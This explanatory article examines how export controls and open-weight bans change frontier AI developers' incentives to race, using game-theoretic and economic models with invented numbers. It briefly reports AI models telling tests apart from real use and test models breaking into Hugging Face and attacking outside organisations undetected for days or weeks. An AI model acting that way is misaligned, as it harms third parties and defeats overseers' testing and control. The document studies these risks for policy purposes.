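# Export controls and open-weight bans: how limiting AI competitors changes developers' incentives

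## What are these measures, and how could they affect the pressure to train risky models?

Governments can limit competition in artificial intelligence (AI) through export controls and open-weight bans. An export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries, companies or people. The United States has applied one to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, with China as the main target. An open-weight ban forbids publishing, hosting or using some or all of the AI models that anyone can download. Supporters defend both measures mainly on national security grounds. Both also affect the companies that stay in the market, but people disagree about how. Some expect a leading company with fewer close rivals to take more care over its next model. Others expect it to hurry because the next model will earn more.

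### Weights, training runs and chips

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights determine what the model produces in response to an input. Training sets the weights by running text through the model, comparing its output with the desired output, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this over trillions of words.

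An open-weight model is one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so anyone with enough hardware can run it outside the developer's own service (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). The weights of a closed model stay with its developer. Customers can use the model only through the developer or a partner, and usually pay by the token (a word or part of a word). Open-source is a stricter term than open-weight. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for.

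For a government, the important difference between closed and open-weight models is control after release. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block accounts, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both kinds, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. Users can copy the weights, run them on private machines and often train away any refusals the developer built in.

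Producing a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a large and costly training run. The run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so access to chips limits who can attempt one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers keep training larger models and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

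A leader is a developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer some months behind that is trying to catch up. The follower needs less computation to reach a given level of capability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it labels speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months later, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one eleventh as much. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.

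Part of the saving comes from model design. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", which processes each token with only a few of the model's parts. Meinhardt and colleagues link this choice to the shortage of computing power that US chip controls created. Because of such designs, a limited supply of chips restricts a follower less than the number of chips would suggest.

A training run is risky when its developer cannot reliably predict or control beforehand what the resulting model will be able to do or how it will behave. Abilities can rise unexpectedly. AISI, which has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.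 Models can also be dangerous before they are released. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes how an OpenAI model under test broke into the website Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, after which Anthropic reported that its own models had attacked three outside organisations. Both companies discovered the breaches only days or weeks later.

### Where a government can act

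A government can intervene at three points: the inputs to training, the release of the weights, and access to the market.

The inputs include chips, which a developer can buy outright or rent from a cloud computing company, so a government can restrict sales, rentals or both. One American tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties to whom exports need a licence. Another input is the answers of a more capable model, which a developer can use to train its own model in a process called distillation. A government or the leading company can try to cut off access to those answers.

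Rules on release determine who may publish weights, and on what conditions. A government could forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, or require tests first. Such a rule applies to developers within the government's reach, so the US government can stop a company in California from publishing weights far more easily than it can stop one in Beijing.

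Market access rules determine who may host, buy or use an existing model. Just Security lists several that US officials floated in 2026, including an emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings with Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from financial regulators. Access can also be conditional. China already requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to satisfy its internet regulator before offering a model to the public, and Just Security proposes safety tests as the American equivalent. Governments can also apply access rules to closed models by deciding which customers or countries a developer may serve.

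The stage at which a restriction applies matters for incentives. A chip control acts before the follower has trained a model and, if it succeeds, makes that model arrive later or makes it weaker. A ban on use does not change the model's capabilities, but it takes away customers in one country. It may not take away all of them even there. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a firm can run downloaded weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators can hardly see which model it is using.

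### Kimi K3 and the American debate

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It also placed above another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot itself wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 465* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. The Nasdaq index fell 1.4% the day after the launch, a drop that MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* linked in part to K3.

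The launch revived plans that US officials had shelved. Tom's Hardware, citing July 20 reporting by Axios, described a renewed push against Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds that included threats of Entity List entries. Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and outside analysts were divided. Nathan Lambert, whom Just Security quotes, thought the dates left too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Anthropic's models was clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it.

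Opposition to a ban came quickly. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". According to Notebookcheck, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was defending open models within four days of the first reports. In a letter, 179 AI companies opposed restrictions, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

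### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much effect a measure can have depends on how close the followers are. The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first closed model that scored as high as an open-weight model on a set of tests, then count the time between the two. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

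Others apply the method to different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
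| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | about 3 months |

Much of the spread comes from which tasks are used. AISI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws, and it did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks, but the larger gap fits a common complaint that open-weight models look best on short, familiar problems.

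Results on public tests can also be misleading, because developers can tune a model to tests that anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Moonshot also ran all of K3's published tests at the maximum effort setting, so the scores overstate the performance customers will get at the cheaper settings they will often use. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He also cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in the quality of its initial training, which comes before the stages where distillation helps most.

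The gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open release cuts it, so an average over several months will differ from a measurement taken just after a release.

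All these figures cover only closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leading company may therefore be further ahead of open-weight followers than any figure in the table shows, and it knows about its own private models when it decides on its next training run.

The gap also shows no single trend. On cyber tasks, AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that it had "broadly held". On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For ordinary customers, three to four months is probably the better guide, since they can buy only what is on sale and mostly want routine work done. For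 dangerous capabilities, the gap of six or seven months on long cyber tasks seems more relevant.

### From a government measure to a developer's decision

A government measure affects a leader's training plans indirectly, by changing how soon the follower has a comparable model and to whom the follower can offer it. That changes the leader's lead time (the number of months it is ahead of the nearest follower) and how much it can expect to earn from a new model. The leader then decides when to train, how large a run to attempt, and how much care to take. Competitive pressure is the part of that decision that comes from what rivals do or may do.

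Followers put pressure on leaders' revenue by charging much less. Tom's Hardware reported that in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens for output from its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* found Chinese open-weight models in the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. If customers can do most of their work on cheap models, leaders will struggle to justify their prices and the investments behind them.

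Slowing the follower does not necessarily reduce the pressure on the leader, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model earns its developer $1 billion a month until a follower matches it, and nothing afterwards, and that the follower will match it on a fixed date. Without any government measure, the leader has four months of earnings, or $4 billion. A chip control that delays the follower by three months raises the total to $7 billion.

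A training run that costs $3 billion makes a $1 billion profit if the leader has four months of earnings, but two months of extra safety testing before release would turn that into a $1 billion loss. With seven months, the leader can do the testing and still make $2 billion. If the run costs $6 billion, no one would start it for four months of earnings. Seven months would bring a $1 billion profit, but one month of extra testing would wipe it out. The same delay to the follower therefore leaves room for caution with the cheaper run, but also makes it profitable to start the larger one and rush it to release.

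A measure can therefore move speed, scale and caution in different directions. A leader with more time might postpone its next training run and make it bigger. It might instead train on schedule and test for longer, or keep the extra profit and change nothing. Evidence that a measure delayed a Chinese model by some months doesn't show which of these the leader did. Release dates are public and outsiders can estimate the size of a run, but caution is the hardest of the three to observe.

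The nearest follower may also be another closed developer, which neither a chip control aimed at China nor a ban on open-weight models would affect. Among frontier models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156 and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, differences well within the index's margin of error. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have taken Kimi off the American market and left the other three competing as before.

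## Why would competition push a developer into a riskier training run?

The leader in the example above knew when its follower would catch up. Real rivals choose how fast to work, and no developer controls the others' choices. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how two developers that would both prefer caution can end up taking the larger risk.

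### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers are each about to start a large training run, and the first to succeed wins a prize worth 100. Each can make its run fast, by skipping some tests and safeguards, or careful. The numbers are again invented:

- A fast run ends in disaster 10% of the time and a careful run 2%.
- A disaster leaves both developers with nothing.
- If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast run beats a careful one 80% of the time.
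- Only the winner's run can cause a disaster, because the loser stops once it has lost.

A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that its run avoids disaster, times 100. If both are careful, each expects 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If both go fast, each expects 0.5 × 0.90 × 100 = 45. If one goes fast and the other is careful, the fast developer expects 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 and the careful one expects 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 = 19.6.

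| Own choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 | 19.6 |
| Fast | 72 | 45 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 72 by going fast and 49 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 45 by going fast and 19.6 by being careful. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast. Each then gets 45 instead of the 49 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 2%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to be careful would help both developers, but either could gain 23 by secretly breaking it.

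A developer with no rival wins the prize whether its training run is careful or fast. The careful run is worth 98 and the fast one 90, so the developer chooses the careful one.

The dilemma arises even if speed gives only a small advantage. At these disaster rates, going fast is the better choice whenever a fast run beats a careful one more than about 54% of the time. But if a fast run ended in disaster more than 39% of the time, a developer would prefer to be careful as long as its rival was careful too, and above 61% it would be careful whatever its rival did. The dilemma is therefore worst when the risk is serious but moderate, or when developers believe it is.

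The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters less. If both runs go ahead and either can end in disaster, going fast still has a higher payoff than being careful, whether the rival is careful (70.6 versus 48.0) or fast (40.5 versus 17.6). The chance of a disaster when both go fast rises to 19%.

Adding a third, weaker developer that wins the prize 10% of the time, whatever the two leaders do, shrinks every payoff in the table by a tenth. Going fast remains the better choice in both columns. If a government then shuts the weaker developer out, the payoffs return to those in the table and both leaders still go fast. The reward for going fast against a careful rival rises from 20.7 to 23, because the leaders no longer lose a tenth of the prizes to the weaker developer.

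The leading developers would change their behaviour only if the government removed the last rival with a real chance of winning. The government was far from doing that in April 2026, when three American closed developers were almost level.

### Does it help to have fewer teams?

Real developers differ in ability and can choose many levels of caution, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. As in the two-developer game, the losers' precautions make no difference to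 that risk.

The maximum µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A small cut in safety can decide the race when µ is low, but cutting corners seldom changes who wins when µ is high, because the teams' capabilities are then usually far apart.

The teams also care about who wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

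The two-developer game had an enmity of 1 because the loser got nothing. If the loser instead got at least 79 of the 100 when its rival succeeded, for example through a shared venture, a developer facing a careful rival would choose to be careful too.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the teams choose in three situations.

**If no team knows any capability, even its own,** all teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, teams choose full safety.

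**When each team knows only its own capability**, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

**Every team knows every capability.** The best team can be careful up to the point where the runner-up would try to overtake it. If the gap in capability between them is Δ, the runner-up would have to set its safety Δ lower than the best team's level, *s*, to overtake, which would give it a payoff of *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the best team chooses that level, again up to 1.

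The table applies the resulting formulas to races between two and five teams.

| What teams know | Teams | Disaster risk at µ = 2, *e* = 1 | Disaster risk at µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | Disaster risk at µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No capabilities | 5 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Their own | 2 | 33% | 19% | 3.0% |
| Their own | 5 | 67% | 44% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 42% | 23% | 10% |
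| Everyone's | 5 | 67% | 45% | 22% |

Lower enmity between teams never increases the risk, and neither does a greater role for skill. Knowledge does increase it, because a team that knows nothing about the race cannot tell when taking a risk would be worthwhile. The risk is usually highest when every team knows everyone's capability, although when enmity is low and skill matters little, this can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

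Fewer teams usually mean less risk. The exception in the table is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Going from five teams to two then raises the risk from 1.3% to 3.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team can win only if all its opponents are weak too, which is more likely with one opponent than with four.

These figures compare races whose teams have random capabilities, but a government may restrict one known rival. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2, known to all, and enmity is 0.5. The best team leads by 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Removing the third team changes neither the lead nor the risk. A chip control that lowered the runner-up from 1.8 to 1.6 would double the lead and cut the risk to 20%. Removing the runner-up would widen the lead to 0.8, enough for the best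 team to choose full safety.

This is a good theoretical argument for holding back the nearest follower, but a chip control aimed at China does not change the gap if that follower is American.

The model also fixes the value of the prize at 1, unlike the earlier example with billions of dollars, so a longer lead can't make a bigger and riskier run worth starting.

Current developers are somewhere between the last two of the three situations. They can test each other's released models, but only the developer of an unreleased model knows how good it is. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects. A merger reduces the number of teams without shutting out a rival. Governments can also be hostile to each other, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an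 AI Race* of a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China.

### What is a month of delay worth?

In both models, the race is a single event. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models it month by month and asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world for a developer to accept it. A developer deciding alone requires a much larger safety gain than an industry that slows down together.

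Gan's model has three identical developers in a period when AI does a growing share of AI research. The period begins with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

Using a powerful model creates danger, and so does training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer there. In Gan's main case the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total risk. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even an industry acting together would have no reason to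 slow down.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as one of those businesses. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the fall in cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe month by month. The hurdle is the smallest benefit for which a developer would accept another month of delay. It has up to three parts:

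- If all developers slow down together, nobody loses ground, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the hurdle is 0.25% a month.
- A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because the other two carry on. It still bears the full cost of its own delay, so the hurdle triples to 0.75%.
- That developer also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5%.

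The private hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month, 33 times the common hurdle. The common hurdle is the monthly discount rate, *r*, and the private hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers. κ (0.075) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
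|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, unlike the two-developer game, removing a rival slows the others. With two developers instead of three, the private hurdle falls from 8.3% to 5.0% a month and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. But the removed developer was as strong as the other two. A follower with little chance of winning the prize barely lowers the leaders' chances, so excluding it would presumably change their hurdles much less. A common rule limiting capability research would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 6% with all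 three developers still operating.

The effect of adding developers also depends on how their hazards combine. In Gan's main case, the developers divide a fixed amount of hazard among themselves. In another version, each developer adds its own fixed amount. The pressure from the prize then peaks at three developers and declines with more, although the total risk still rises with each added developer from one to five.

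The share of the problem due to the reward for speed is harder to determine than the table suggests. The reward and developers' failure to count the full hazard of their own research multiply each other, so the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the reward first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counted the full hazard, removing the reward would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%.

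All of these numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the three developers chose to put half their computing power into capability research. The model shows how much developers would have to want the prize to race this hard, but it can't show that they really do.

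A lower estimate of the danger weakens the result. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the private hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common hurdle, and the prize accounts for 44% of the gap on average. Gan's method stops working below about 12%, because three developers would then put more than half their computing power into capability research even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a general estimate.

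Racing reduces the benefit of spending more on safety. In the model, if every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers would raise capability research from 50% to 75% in response. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if they made the same change under a common rule. Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it lowers the risk somewhat but does not slow the race.

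Revenue from customers doesn't enter the developers' payoffs, so the effect of free models on a leader's income is outside the model.

### Would publishing everything stop the race?

One other way to slow down in the model is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form. All developers then have the same knowledge, and a discovery by one moves the others forward by the same amount.

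Nobody can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Slowing down also no longer puts one developer at a disadvantage for a benefit that all of them share. If one of three developers slows down, it delays the whole industry and reduces the hazard, each by a third as much as a joint slowdown would. Because the delay and the benefit shrink by the same proportion, each developer's hurdle returns to the common 0.25% a month. Developers free to choose would then do as little capability research as under the common rule.

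A delay before publication brings back part of the race, because the developer that made the discovery keeps its lead until it publishes. Gan gives no figures for different delays, but the formula for the prize gives a rough idea of the effect. A three-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.25, a six-month lead by 1.57 and a one-year lead by 2.5. Private research has a similar effect, because a developer can still pull ahead with work it keeps out of the shared pool.

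This result is about published findings rather than published weights, so supporters of open-weight models can't directly use it to argue against a ban. People who have the weights can run, modify or distil a model, but they can't see how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed or how to train the next model. Many open-weight developers also publish technical reports, but the notable releases that Mozilla examined all left out the data recipe.

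Who publishes also matters. In the ideal case, every developer, including the leader, publishes at the same time, but in 2026 mainly followers published. A leader could read their reports, use whatever was new in them and keep its own findings secret. If anything, that would lengthen the leader's head start.

Gan's proposition therefore gives no reason to think that releases such as Kimi K3 slow the race, or that banning them would speed it up. It does suggest that a wider ban could increase the pressure if it also stopped leading developers from sharing capability findings with each other. Publishing those findings complicates export controls because they also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Sharing them only among domestic developers would require some limit on foreign access. The model also considers only the danger of losing control of an AI system, not the harm that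 criminals might do with a downloaded one.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Gan calculates what happens if one of the three developers promises to limit its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, whatever its rivals do. The other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction if the limit bound everyone. The developer that kept its promise would also fall far behind in the contest for the prize.

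Anthropic had promised to pause development under certain conditions even if its competitors did not, but it dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision while gathering signatures for a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The models explain why a developer might make this decision, but they don't show that it was right. A developer that pauses alone gives up a lot and leaves most of the danger in place, but in Gan's scenario the pause still removes 18 percentage points of risk.

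A developer gives up less by keeping a conditional promise than an unconditional one. In the two-developer game, each developer could promise to be careful as long as the other is. If each would notice in time when the other sped up, breaking the promise would lead both to go fast, for a payoff of 45 each, so both do better to keep it and get 49. If the rival would notice only after the race is over, breaking the promise yields 72 and the arrangement collapses. Conditional promises therefore work only if developers can observe each other's conduct during training, and most of that conduct is private.

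OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a condition about rivals. The framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires as its models become more dangerous. Models with "High" capability, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, need safeguards before release. Models with "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented threats, also need them during development. A section on marginal risk covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements for that type of capability, but only if it:

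- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The framework includes the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause from the start. They objected to the line that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", which comes from the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement. The announcement then lists similar conditions.

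An open-weight release is an obvious way to trigger the clause. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so one with High capability would rarely have protection comparable to a closed model's. OpenAI could then easily meet the requirement to remain more protective than the other developer. The main constraint would be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

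A chip control that prevented a follower from training such a model would also keep this clause from being triggered. An American ban on hosting or using the model probably would not, because the clause concerns the risk of severe harm in the world, and the weights would still be available elsewhere.

The wording dates from April 2025 and may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework when it classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

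The same episode is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, because OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Constantin reports that it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for about two weeks and put its largest frontier run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs for its most capable training runs. The company had just learned from the Hugging Face break-in that it had underestimated one of its models. In the two-developer game, a developer that raises its estimate of the danger far enough will choose caution even against a fast rival. OpenAI may also have lost little ground by pausing briefly.

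OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its rivals too. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other leading developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In a post on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes common safety standards but also credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

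## Does a strong free model make the next large training run more or less profitable?

In Gan's analysis, developers compete for a prize whose value doesn't depend on what customers pay. In practice, a developer has to recover the cost of a training run from customers, and a free model limits what they will pay. Before starting a run, the developer compares what it would earn with a new model to what it would earn with the old one. A free model can lower both figures, so it may increase or reduce the difference between them.

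### How a free model limits the price

The researcher Jessica Taylor set out a simple economic model of this decision in 2024. One company sells access to a closed AI model, and its customers can use the best open-weight model for free. Training is the only cost. An AI model that cost *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) dollars a day to each customer, and models that are more expensive to train are worth more.

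Suppose the open model cost *x* to train and the closed model cost a larger amount, *y*. A customer who refuses to pay still gets a value of *f*(*x*) a day from the open model, so the company can charge at most *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day for the closed one. With *n* customers over *m* days, its revenue is at most *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

A better open model reduces this revenue. If the company has nothing to sell yet, the reward for training its first model falls by the same amount. But a company that already sells *y* and is considering an upgrade, *z*, compares two revenues:

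*nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) − *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) = *nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*))

The value of the open model, *f*(*x*), cancels out of the gain from upgrading because it reduces the company's revenue by the same amount with or without the upgrade. An open model that never improves therefore doesn't affect that gain, however good it is, as long as it is worse than the company's current closed model.

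*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result about spending on safety. In its economic model, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms and decides how much to invest in making it safer. A free alternative strengthens the firms' bargaining position, so the provider collects lower fees. But extra safety training still raises the fees by as much as before, so the provider invests the same amount. Firms that switch to the free model generally end up with less safety training, because they no longer benefit from the provider's. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

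In Taylor's model, an open model starts to matter when it improves enough to overtake the closed one. Suppose it stays at *x* for *k* days, after which a new release raises it to *x*′, better than *y* but worse than *z*. If the company doesn't upgrade, it earns *nk*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) in the first *k* days and nothing afterwards, because customers have something better for free. If it upgrades at once, it earns *nk*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) and then *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)). The gain from upgrading is the difference:

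*nk*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)) + *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′))

Each day, the upgrade is worth its advantage over the best model customers could otherwise use. Until day *k*, that is the company's own old model. Afterwards, it is the new open model, which is better than the old one, so the upgrade's advantage is smaller.

### A ban that makes an upgrade profitable

As an invented example, suppose the company has one million customers and looks 360 days ahead. Each day, the open model is worth $10 to each customer, the company's current model is worth $16, and an upgrade would be worth $24. On day 120, a new open model worth $18 comes out.

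If the company doesn't upgrade, it charges $6 a day for 120 days and then earns nothing. If it upgrades, it charges $14 a day for 120 days and $6 a day for the other 240. Suppose a government stops all of these customers from using the new open model, so the $10 version remains the best free alternative all year. The company can then charge $6 a day for all 360 days without the upgrade, or $14 a day with it.

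| | Open model improves on day 120 | Ban on using the improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the upgrade | $0.72 billion | $2.16 billion |
| Revenue with the upgrade | $3.12 billion | $5.04 billion |
| Gain from upgrading | $2.40 billion | $2.88 billion |

If the upgrade costs $2.6 billion to train, the company loses $0.2 billion on it when the open model improves and makes $0.28 billion when the government bans the open model. The company therefore trains it only under the ban.

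Weaker measures can have the same effect. A ban that covered half the customers would raise the gain to $2.64 billion, still just enough to pay for the run. A chip control that delayed the new open model would add $2 million to the gain for each day of delay, so the company would break even on the upgrade with a 100-day delay.

### A ban that lets a developer hold back

The same numbers can produce the opposite result if the developer cares about more than profit. Suppose the upgrade costs $2 billion and the company has fixed costs of $1 billion, such as salaries and rent. Its managers think the upgrade is dangerous and would give up as much as $1 billion of profit to avoid training it, but they won't let the company go bankrupt.

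| | Open model improves on day 120 | Ban on using the improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the company holds back | −$0.28 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Profit if it upgrades | $0.12 billion | $2.04 billion |

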